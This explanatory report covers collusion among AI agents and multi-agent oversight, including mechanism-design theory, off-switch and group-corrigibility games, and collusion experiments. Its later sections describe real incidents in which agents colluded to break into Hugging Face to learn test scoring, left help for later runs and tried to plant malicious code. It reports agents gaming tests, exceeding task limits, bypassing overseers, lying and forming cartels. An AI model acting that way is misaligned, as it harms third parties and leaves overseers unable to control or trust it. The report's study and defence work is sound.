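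The method depends on what the agents want. If a coalition valued exclusive knowledge at 100 points instead of 10, *α* could be no higher than 0.06 and the process would take about 17 rounds. A principal who doesn't know the payoffs can use a version that resists coalitions of fewer than a third of the agents. But no version works against a coalition that would rather nobody learned the secret, because stopping the process wouldn't punish it.

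A trusted mediator makes many other robust equilibria possible, and agents can sometimes replace it by exchanging messages. Halpern reports that they can always do so if there are more than 3*k* + 3*t* of them, even if they do not know one another's payoffs. For a coalition of two (*k* = 2) and one unpredictable agent (*t* = 1), that means at least ten agents. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) proves that when messages can be delayed indefinitely, some robust equilibria need a mediator unless there are more than 4*k* + 4*t* agents, or at least 13 in this example.

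### An auction that rewards honesty

Some rules give a stronger assurance than a Nash equilibrium but still fail against two colluders. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it, whatever the others bid, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays.

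Suppose a firm auctions an hour of computing time to three agents that value it at 100, 90 and 50 points. If all bid honestly, the first agent wins and pays 90, for a gain of 10. If the second agent agrees to stay out, the first pays only 50. The firm loses 40 points, which the two colluders can share.

*Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) shows that a ring of colluding bidders gains if and only if it includes the two bidders with the highest values. If the agents that value the hour at 100 and 50 collude, the price is still 90. But bidders don't know who will have the highest values, so each can expect to gain more from a larger ring. If all three agents join and the firm has set no minimum price, they pay nothing.

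The second-price rule that makes honest bidding safe for a lone bidder also makes collusion easier to sustain, because the ring doesn't need to force its members to keep the agreement. The first agent still bids 100, so to win, the second would have to bid more than 100 and pay 100 for something it values at 90. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the first agent would have to bid just above 50 to benefit from the collusion. The second agent could then bid slightly more and gain almost 40. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2007) finds that rings that cannot control their members' bids can eliminate all competition among those members in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones.

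The seller can respond by setting a minimum price. Graham and Marshall find that this minimum should rise with the size of the ring. In this example, a minimum of 80 would limit the firm's loss to 10 points, but the hour would have gone unsold if the highest value had been 70. Collusion at ordinary auctions seems common. Graham and Marshall quote a retired auctioneer who, in 40 years, had never attended an auction without a ring.

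### Paying a supervisor to report

Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion between a monitor and the agent it checks has three parties: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who can see things the principal cannot. In an example from the working-paper version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a worker makes parts, and an engineer samples them and reports how many are faulty.

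If the engineer acts alone, the principal can pay a fixed salary. The engineer then has nothing to gain by lying, and the principal can base the worker's pay on the reports. But if the worker can secretly pay the engineer, both gain when the engineer understates the number of faults. In the extreme case where the principal sees only that parts have arrived, Tirole concludes that the engineer is not worth hiring. If the principal can also observe something related to quality, such as later complaints, it can tie the engineer's pay to that.

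The principal can try to outbid the agent for the supervisor's report. Suppose hiding a bad report is worth 100 to the agent, and side payments lose 40% of their value because the agent and supervisor have to conceal them. The agent will pay up to 100, of which the supervisor receives 60, so the principal must offer more than 60 for each bad report. Without collusion, a supervisor on a fixed salary would report for nothing, or for a token bonus if it needed a reason to prefer honesty.

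A harsher penalty for the agent requires a larger bonus for the supervisor, which affects how severely the principal can punish. If the principal doubles the penalty for faults, hiding a report becomes worth 200 to the agent, and the supervisor's bonus has to exceed 120. A bonus also gives the supervisor a reason to invent bad reports, if it can. Tirole's formal model avoids this problem by assuming that a supervisor can conceal evidence but not forge it.

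The agent may instead pay the supervisor not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility and the cost of supervision to Tirole's model. They find that the principal can ignore this kind of bribe if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Otherwise, the principal also has to make looking worthwhile for the supervisor.

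Tirole cites studies of French public bodies as evidence that supervisors collude. Foremen in these studies usually sided with their workers and gave superiors unreliable information. He argues that long relationships make such coalitions easier to sustain, which may explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Rotating AI supervisors would achieve less if the new supervisor were another instance of the same model. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) also considers imposing sanctions and rewarding whistleblowers.

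### What colluders do not know about each other

Tirole's supervisor and agent can agree on a price because each knows what the other stands to gain or lose. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) studies colluders who hide information from each other, such as their own costs. This makes collusion harder, because each member may misstate its position to get a larger share.

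Suppose a supervisor would lose a bonus of 30 by hiding a report, and now receives the full amount of any side payment from the agent. Hiding the report is worth either 100 or 40 to the agent, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. If the supervisor asks for a payment of 39, the agent always accepts, and the supervisor gains 9. If it asks for 99, the agent accepts half the time, and the supervisor gains 34.5 on average. It therefore asks for 99, and the deal fails when hiding the report is worth 40, even though a price between 30 and 40 would have benefited both.

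According to Che and Kim's *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (2006), Laffont and Martimort showed that a principal can exploit this difficulty so that collusion costs it nothing, provided the agents' private information is uncorrelated. If the information is correlated, preventing collusion is costly. Both results came from models with two agents and two possible types of each. Che and Kim extended the result for uncorrelated information to a much wider range of cases. They also showed that with more than two agents, collusion usually need not cost the principal anything even when the information is correlated.

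A principal can also create secrets between the supervisor and the agent. In *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2018), the principal sets the parties' pay at random and tells only the supervisor the result. Suppose the supervisor's bonus for a bad report is either 20 or 80, with equal probability, and hiding the report is worth 100 to the agent. If the agent offers just over 80, the supervisor always accepts, and the agent gains almost 20. If the agent offers just over 20, the supervisor accepts half the time, and the agent gains almost 40 on average. The agent therefore makes the lower offer, and half of the bad reports reach the principal. If the bonus were fixed at 50, the average of the two, the agent could always bribe the supervisor with slightly more than 50, and no bad reports would reach the principal.

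Their full mechanism makes every collusive bargain fail and gives the supervisor no extra pay on average. But it assumes that the supervisor cares only about its own pay.

### Whether instances of one model keep secrets

Two instances of one model may lack the private information that hinders collusion. They have the same weights, so each may be able to work out what the other would accept by considering what it would accept itself. Quesada (2002), in *Modeling collusion as an informed principal problem*, explains that colluders with the same information will maximize their joint benefit, however they divide it. If they have private information, each may hide some of it to get a better deal, even when this reduces their joint benefit.

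One instance may have read an invoice that the other has not seen, or received a secret bonus. It could disclose this, but a selfish partner has reason to doubt what it says. For example, a supervisor with a bonus of 20 would like the agent to believe that the bonus is 80. If both instances want the same outcome, neither gains by misleading the other, so the secret gives the principal little protection.

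They may not need payments either. Return to the case where hiding a report is worth 100 to the agent and side payments lose 40%. As with the debaters, let *w* be how much the supervisor values the agent's points relative to its own. A payment can make silence worth 60 to the supervisor, and without any payment, silence is worth 100*w*. The bonus for reporting must exceed the larger of these:

bonus > max(60, 100*w*)

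If *w* is 0.9, the principal has to pay more than 90. An auditor searching for bribes would find none in that case, because the supervisor values the points more if the agent keeps them, so the agent makes no side payment.

The timing of collusion also matters. Laffont and Martimort assumed that agents collude only after accepting the principal's terms. Quesada shows that if they collude beforehand, and can punish a partner who refuses, the contract that would be best without collusion no longer works. If training produced a disposition to cooperate with other instances, it would be in place before any principal assigned the instances their roles.

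Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, found that a principal can come close to the best possible outcome despite collusion when two agents' private information is almost perfectly correlated. The agents in that theory have separate interests, which the principal can set against each other. Instances of one model might have similarly correlated information, but the result does not cover instances that share a goal.

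How far instances share goals is an empirical question. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that, across 529 pairings of models in four cooperative games, models with more similar internal representations cooperated more. Cooperation was the desired result in these games, and most of them let each player see the other's reasoning after every round. The finding makes it more plausible that similar models would collude, but the study did not measure whether they would do so against an overseer.

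### Rewarding the group as a whole

If agents might act as one, the principal can set rewards that would work for a single agent. Che and Kim call this selling the firm to the coalition. In their example, scaled here to dollars, a buyer needs a job done by one of two suppliers, each with a cost equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300. A second-price auction costs the buyer $200 on average if the suppliers compete and $300 if they collude.

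In Che and Kim's version, the lower bidder still does the job, but the buyer pays a fixed $200 to the higher bidder, who pays the lower bidder its bid. The pair receives $200 no matter how they bid. If their costs are $60 and $150, the most they can earn together is $140, when the cheaper supplier does the work. The auction already leads to that result, so they gain nothing by colluding, even if they know each other's costs. The general version, for cases where the principal wants something other than the most efficient result, however, depends on the colluders having secrets from each other.

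For oversight, the group's reward would have to fall by the full amount of any harm it caused. A firm could deduct a $10,000 loss from what ten purchasing agents earn together, but no reward is large enough to cover a catastrophe. As in debate, the agents must also care more about the reward than about any outside goal they share. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an agent accepts shutdown because it is uncertain about what people want.

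## Accepting shutdown alone and in a group

An agent is corrigible if it will wait for human approval and accept correction or shutdown. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve them once it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a single agent that wants to help people would leave its off switch alone. Later work shows that several such agents may behave differently together.

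### The off-switch game

The game has one agent and one person. The agent has an action in mind but does not know how much it is worth to the person, and the action may do harm. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can wait, which lets the person approve the action or switch the agent off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The agent and the person have the same goal. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 3 points or −1, and the person knows which. Acting is worth 1 point on average. Waiting for the person's decision is worth 1.5, because the person approves the action only if it is good. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is better whenever the action could be either good or bad.

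The result depends on the agent being uncertain about the action's value. An agent that already knows the value learns nothing by asking, so any chance of a human mistake is a reason not to defer to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

In the model of human error, the person approves an action worth *u* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*/*β*)). When *β* is close to 0, the person almost never errs, and when it is very large, the person approves any action with probability close to 1/2. With *β* = 1, the person approves an action worth 3 points 95% of the time, one worth 1 point 73% of the time, and one worth −1 point 27% of the time.

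Suppose the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the agent is willing to wait exactly when:

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*)

With *σ* = 2 and *β* = 1, the threshold is 2. The agent waits if it expects the action to be worth 1.5 points and acts if it expects 2.5. If it expects −2.5, it switches itself off. The threshold is lower when the person is less reliable. With *β* = 2 it is 1, so an agent that expects 1.5 points would act instead of waiting.

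The threshold depends on whether the person loses more value by rejecting good actions than they save by rejecting bad ones. With *β* = 1, the person rejects an action worth −1 about 2.7 times as often as one worth 1. If the agent expects 1.5 points, it considers a value of 1 about 2.1 times as likely as −1, so rejections save more than they lose. If it expects 2.5 points, that ratio rises to 3.5, and rejections lose more than they save. The same result holds for every other pair of opposite values.

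A designer could make an agent wait more often by making it less certain, but an agent that is less certain than its evidence justifies is also less useful.

### Limits of the single-agent result

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an agent has code that deletes files. The code suits either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the agent knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which version is running. The payoffs are:

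| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version running | 3 | −5 |
| New version running | −1 | 5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the agent always waits, the user's best policy is to approve only when the new version is running, for an average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old-version code without asking and waits only with new-version code. The agent therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user whose interests it shares. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user more information, or the agent less, can make the agent wait less often.

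Ryan Carey also objected, in an argument summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, that the original assurances assume the agent's design contains no errors, and that an agent with mistaken beliefs may evade correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes building corrigibility into a small set of goals instead of relying on uncertainty.

### Two agents and one overseer

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several agents that choose at the same time whether to act, wait or switch off. All of them want what the human overseer wants, but they may have different beliefs about it. The paper defines corrigibility at two levels:

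- An agent is individually corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off when all the other agents are off.
- A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options. The definition considers only equilibria in which agents do not choose at random.

In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so the result is 40% of what the first would have earned alone plus 60% of what the second would have earned alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. With *β* = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so both agents are individually corrigible. Their expected payoffs, with agent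 1's first, are:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Acting then raises agent 2's payoff from 0.03 to 0.10. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to act, although both expect much more from waiting together. If one agent waits, the manager may run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. It can prevent this by launching its own campaign.

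An earlier version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) describes a cyber crisis between two nations, each with an AI agent that can act at once or wait for human approval. Each side gets 6 points if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, since an agent scores lower if it alone switches. An agent scores higher by acting only if the other side is more than two thirds likely to act. It may therefore act because it thinks the other side probably will, even though both would score higher by waiting.

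### When corrigibility carries over to a group

Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of several actions together is the sum of their separate values, a group is corrigible exactly when each member is. This holds for any number of agents and almost any beliefs. Under this condition, even a fallible overseer in their model judges each action separately. Agent 2's choice therefore changes agent 1's expected payoff by the same amount for all three of agent 1's options, so agent 1 still prefers to wait.

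When values don't simply add up, an agent has to consider what its action contributes given what the others do. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's contribution is:

*z* = (value of both actions together) − (value of agent 2's action alone)

Agent 1 is willing to wait in that case exactly when its beliefs about *z* pass the single-agent test. In the advertising example, *z* is 0.4 times the difference between what campaign 1 and campaign 2 would earn alone. Agent 1 expects *z* to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. This mean is above the threshold of 0.32 / 2 = 0.16, so the agent acts. If it expected the same earnings from both campaigns, the mean of *z* would be 0 and it would wait.

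A fixed bonus for acting together can also break group corrigibility. Suppose *σ* and *β* are both 1 and an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5. If the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, the agent's expected contribution rises to 0.55 when the other agent acts, so it acts too.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" and report that groups also fail under other rules, such as when the joint value is the larger or the smaller of the two values. But a small departure from additivity affects only agents already close to the threshold. In the bonus example, an agent that expected its action to be worth 0 would still wait when the other acted, because its expected contribution would be only 0.15. With such a small departure, individual corrigibility no longer guarantees group corrigibility,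 but many groups would still be corrigible.

### How serious the failures are

The group definition is strict because a single bad equilibrium is enough to fail it. The two nations fail even though waiting together is also an equilibrium and gives each twice as much. A worst-case guarantee must cover the bad equilibrium, but the existence of that equilibrium does not show how often agents would reach it. The advertising example is stronger evidence because it has no better equilibrium without random choices.

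A group can also fail the definition harmlessly, by having agents that switch themselves off when they should have asked. Agrawal and colleagues mapped the equilibria of the advertising rule for agents that expected the same from both actions. Some agents switched off, but none acted without approval.

In other cases the definition is too lenient. Suppose either of two actions alone would score −2, both together would score −1, and doing nothing would score 0. Everyone knows these scores, and the overseer never errs. If agent 2 acts, the total is −1 whether agent 1 acts or waits for the overseer, because the overseer would approve agent 1's action to limit the damage. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium. The group still counts as corrigible, since neither agent would do worse by waiting. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025)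 excludes this case by requiring that both agents asking the human be the only equilibrium.

Human error matters more than the agents' uncertainty. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the agents are certain of all the values and the overseer is perfectly rational, waiting is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than any other option, whatever the other agent does. This holds for every possible set of values, so it also holds on average for uncertain agents. In this model, an agent strictly prefers to bypass the overseer only if the overseer might choose wrongly. But a more reliable overseer does not always help. Dable-Heath and colleagues found cases in which agents that were unsure whether their interests conflicted asked less often as the human became more rational.

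### Learning from other agents' interruptions

A similar problem affects agents that learn by trial and error. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not teach it to avoid being interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that a learning method that makes a single agent safely interruptible can fail to do so when several agents learn separately.

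In one example, two self-driving cars travel on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam's car still obeys him, but he is now afraid to brake.

The proof uses a simpler game, in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and score a point if they match. Interruptions force agent A to choose 0 and agent B to choose 1. A sees only its own choices and rewards, so the more often B is interrupted, the less A learns to value 0. The guarantee still holds if every agent can see what all the others did, or if all agents receive a signal whenever any of them is interrupted and discard that step. Discarding steps can waste a lot of experience. If ten agents are each interrupted independently 10% of the time, only about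 35% of steps remain.

### What testing one agent at a time leaves out

The individual test for corrigibility covers only the case where every other agent is off. A developer could also test each agent against everything the others might do. If waiting is strictly best for every agent in every case, then every agent waiting is the only equilibrium. But with ten agents and three options each, the developer would have to test each agent against 3^9 = 19,683 combinations of the others' choices.

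Even this test would not cover collusion. The two nations and the advertising agents fail because they cannot coordinate. They would gain by agreeing to wait, so the outcome where both act is not a strong equilibrium. Agrawal and colleagues do not allow communication in their model. They think communication could help agents coordinate on waiting but could also let agents mislead one another.

Agents may also gain by agreeing to bypass the overseer, even when values add up. Suppose *σ* and *β* are both 1, and each of two agents expects its own action to be worth 0.4 and the other's to be worth 2. Each is unsure enough about its own action to wait, but would rather see the other's go ahead without a fallible overseer. Each agent then expects:

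| | Other agent waits | Other agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| It acts | 2.20 | 2.40 |

Waiting is better for each agent whatever the other does, so the pair passes both the individual and the group test. But if they agree to act together, each expects a payoff of 2.40 instead of 2.24. Each would then gain slightly by going back to waiting, so the agreement lasts only if they can commit to it or care about each other's payoffs. If they had the same beliefs about both actions, they would have no reason to make this agreement, because both would be uncertain enough about each action to want the overseer's opinion.

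All these games assume that agents want only what the overseer wants. With *σ* = 2, *β* = 1 and an expected value of 0, waiting is worth about 0.6 points more than acting. So an agent would not wait if acting gained it 1 point from some other goal, such as keeping another agent running. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model it evaluated sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, although nobody had given the models that goal.

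## How separate agents come to act together

Before agents can collude, they have to settle on the same plan. They can do this by exchanging messages, by guessing what the others will choose, or by having the same tendencies from the start.

### Messages, expectations and shared weights

Agents can coordinate most flexibly by exchanging messages. For example, three purchasing agents that want to send money to the same worthless supplier can choose the supplier, divide up the payments and change the plan if the supplier's account closes. But their messages leave evidence, unless they use a covert channel.

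A Schelling point is an option that separate parties pick without talking because each expects the others to pick it. Two people who have lost each other in a railway station may both go to the main clock. Each has to want to meet and expect the other to go there, even if neither prefers the clock to other meeting places.

Shared weights can lead agents to make the same choice even without such expectations. If a model tends to choose the first supplier on any list, two of its instances may choose the same supplier without either knowing that the other exists.

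### Matching without messages

Suppose two agents each pick one of 100 suppliers. If both choose at random, the second has a one in 100 chance of picking whatever the first picked, so they match 1% of the time. Now suppose both favour the same supplier and pick it with probability 0.7, and otherwise choose evenly among the other 99. The chance of a match is:

0.7² + 99 × (0.3 / 99)² ≈ 0.491

The agents match about 49% of the time, although neither is trying to. The result depends on how strongly they favour an option and on whether it is the same one:

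| How the two agents choose | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| At random | 1% |
| Same favourite, picked 70% of the time | 49% |
| Same favourite, picked 95% of the time | 90% |
| Different favourites, each picked 70% of the time | 0.5% |

Two models that tend to choose different options match less often than two agents that choose at random. Using different models can therefore reduce accidental matches, but only if their tendencies differ. Different models would still often choose an option that stands out to all of them, such as the first on a list or a round number.

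Larger groups rarely agree completely. If ten agents each pick the favourite with probability 0.7, all ten do so only 2.8% of the time. But a coalition may not need everyone. If a rule requires six approvals, six agents would be enough to pass a bad action, and at least six of the ten pick the favourite 85% of the time.

Two instances that are trying to make the same choice can match more often. Each can work out which supplier it would normally favour, predict that the other will reach the same answer, and pick that supplier every time instead of 70% of the time. Shared weights therefore make Schelling points easier to find.

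Silent matching works less well for complicated plans. If two agents have to match on five separate choices and have a 49% chance of matching on each, they match on all five only about 3% of the time. Agents that can send messages don't face this problem.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Much of the research on collusion among AI systems concerns markets, where pricing programs may keep prices high without any human agreeing to it. A small example shows how two sellers can do this in silence. Each day, both choose a high or a low price, and they earn:

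| | Seller B charges high | Seller B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A charges high | $50 each | A gets $10, B gets $80 |
| Seller A charges low | A gets $80, B gets $10 | $30 each |

If the market opens only once, each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. But suppose the market opens again the next day with probability *δ*, and each seller charges the high price until the other undercuts it, then charges the low price for good. A seller that undercuts gets $80 once and $30 a day afterwards, instead of $50 a day. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable when:

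50 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 80 + 30*δ* / (1 − *δ*), which means *δ* ≥ 0.6

With *δ* at 0.9, a seller can expect $500 in total if it keeps the price high and $350 if it undercuts. The sellers can both gain from repetition, unlike debaters in a zero-sum game, because customers, who are not players in the game, pay the difference. Two agents that review each other's work every day could keep approving faulty work for the same reason, harming their operator.

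Recent AI agents have also formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing simulated businesses. Anderson reports that Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals after Anthropic introduced training meant to protect them from hostile agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. When it left both out of the training for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

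### What agents do with a private channel

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tested whether agents on the same team form coalitions when they have the opportunity. They used three tasks:

- In the hospital task, agents for different departments schedule patients, and another agent distributes supplies.
- In the software task, each agent picks a job from a shared list. The team scores more for urgent jobs and for a good match with the agents' skills, and loses points if two agents pick the same job.
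- In the meeting task, agents choose times that suit as many participants as possible.

The agents first discuss their plans for several rounds and then act. Because each task has an exact scoring rule, the experimenters can calculate how far the team falls short of the best joint result. They call this shortfall regret:

regret = best possible team score − actual team score

If the best possible score is 100 and the team scores 85, its regret is 15. Regret doesn't show whether some agents have gained at the others' expense, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average minus the members' average. If outsiders could each have earned 4 more points and members only 1 more, the advantage is 3.

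In the main experiment, two agents picked at random got a private channel in addition to the public one. Their instructions did not mention collusion or secrecy. Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models with and without the private channel and had GPT-5.4 rate the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

With the private channel, the pair's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models. The paper concludes that most models tend to collude without being prompted, but this count is weak evidence. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for at least 11 models about a third of the time. The advantage rose by 0.31 on average (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the true effect could be zero or negative.

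The effect on conversations was clearer. The judge's ratings rose by 0.51 points on average, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. But some of the behavior the judge detected may have been teamwork. In one unprompted exchange, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which also helps the team. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues could not separate that effect from the effect of secrecy.

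The best evidence that unprompted collusion affects actions comes from one model, GPT-4.1-mini. In 50 matched pairs of runs, the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because they chose the model for the longer test after seeing its high first result. Larger models tended to gain less advantage than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low advantage in all three tasks, even when prompted to maximize the pair's joint reward.

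### Plans that agents do not carry out

When the prompt told the pair to maximize their joint reward, their advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. Ratings of how suspicious their conversations looked rose by at least one point for 15 models, compared with two without that prompt. But the models whose conversations looked more suspicious did not gain more advantage. The correlation between the two was −0.24 without the prompt and −0.14 with it, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

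Agents often planned to collude and then picked actions that did not help the coalition, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the software task, for example, colluding instances of Kimi K2 left better jobs untaken, and letting them choose first barely helped. An overseer who reads only the messages would find these agents highly suspicious but could overlook a pair that says little and gains more.

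More aggressive instructions did not make collusion more effective. In one comparison, telling Kimi K2 agents to maximize the coalition's reward gave them a larger advantage than telling them to deceive and manipulate the others.

A coalition's success also depended on its members' roles in the team. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved the goals in their prompts. When told to sabotage the hospital at their own expense, they raised the team's regret to between 0.16 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 in normal operation. Coalitions of departments alone had less control and were less successful.

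Colluders also had more influence when there were more of them. In the meeting task, several agents repeated the same false claim, such as that a colleague would be away all week. The other agents' belief in the claim grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, though the effect on the team's score was often smaller.

These experiments used short tasks with known scoring rules, most teams consisted of instances of one model, and the experimenters knew who was in the coalition. The experiments show that agents can form coalitions under these conditions, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

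### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents coordinated on a far larger scale during a test that was not about collusion. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Each agent had its own task and was not supposed to have contact with the others. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

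About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that they gained access to parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and almost all the rest were of GPT-5.6 Sol.

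The message board began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked whether others had any ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and OpenAI found that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents with impossible tasks shared an interest in finding a general way to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

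The agents divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

The agents spent days looking for ways around a check that OpenAI had never implemented. They all believed that the scoring system would read their records to see how they had obtained their answers, and the messages they exchanged did not correct this mistake.

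### How much oversight the agents were under

OpenAI had turned off safeguards it uses in its products so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. Anderson writes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring systems. OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning was not running on these tests, and estimates that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR did not check this estimate.

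Conventional security alerts were still active, and on June 27, during an earlier run, one led staff to discover that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, but agents set up a new one on July 8, a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again on July 19, several days after the attack ended.

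The incident therefore shows that many instances can coordinate a complex attack when nobody is watching their reasoning, but not how well they would have done against an active monitor. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI ran the models with the instructions and software from its coding product, and their tendency to break into infrastructure outside their task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. The agents' behaviour in July is a poor guide to how often the same models would break into such infrastructure in normal use.

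### Why the agents joined

Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scoring system or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
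| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents therefore had reasons of their own to join. But some agents near the end of their allotted work also volunteered, to help the group, for experiments that could ruin their own task and whose results they would never see. Other agents pressured them to do it. The sacrifice was often small, since many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of success. METR saw few explicit trades and no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

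The agents on the board behaved as if *w*, the weight an agent gives to another's reward in the debate and bribery examples, were above zero, which matters for guarantees that rest on incentives. A principal who assumed that each agent cared only about its own score would have expected few volunteers for experiments that helped only the others.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to e-mail a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But these doubts seldom changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting humans or reporting the activity externally, but none did.

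The coordination was also far from perfect, which shows that a group can cause harm without being well organized. Agents agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing an action, then sometimes ignored them. One gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky step. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent, and several crashed their own runs.

### Signs that shared weights helped

The agents in this incident coordinated mainly through messages, but their similarity probably made those messages more effective. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context. It suggests that instances of the same model working on similar tasks may already share much of that context.

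The agents also had the same ideas independently. Some started a message board about five hours before another agent, who did not know about it, started the main one. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, also about five hours apart. In the matching example, two agents choose the same supplier because they have the same favourite. Here, instances of one model in similar situations found the same solutions to practical problems.

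The agents' similar circumstances could also explain this. They were stuck on related tasks with the same few tools, so agents based on different models might have searched in the same places. No one has repeated the incident with a mixture of models, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Agents that left help for later runs

Agents don't have to run at the same time to cooperate. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges in 122 separate runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and instructions for using them, which later agents found and used.

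This was one of several kinds of unsanctioned behaviour. AISI identified 19 such actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

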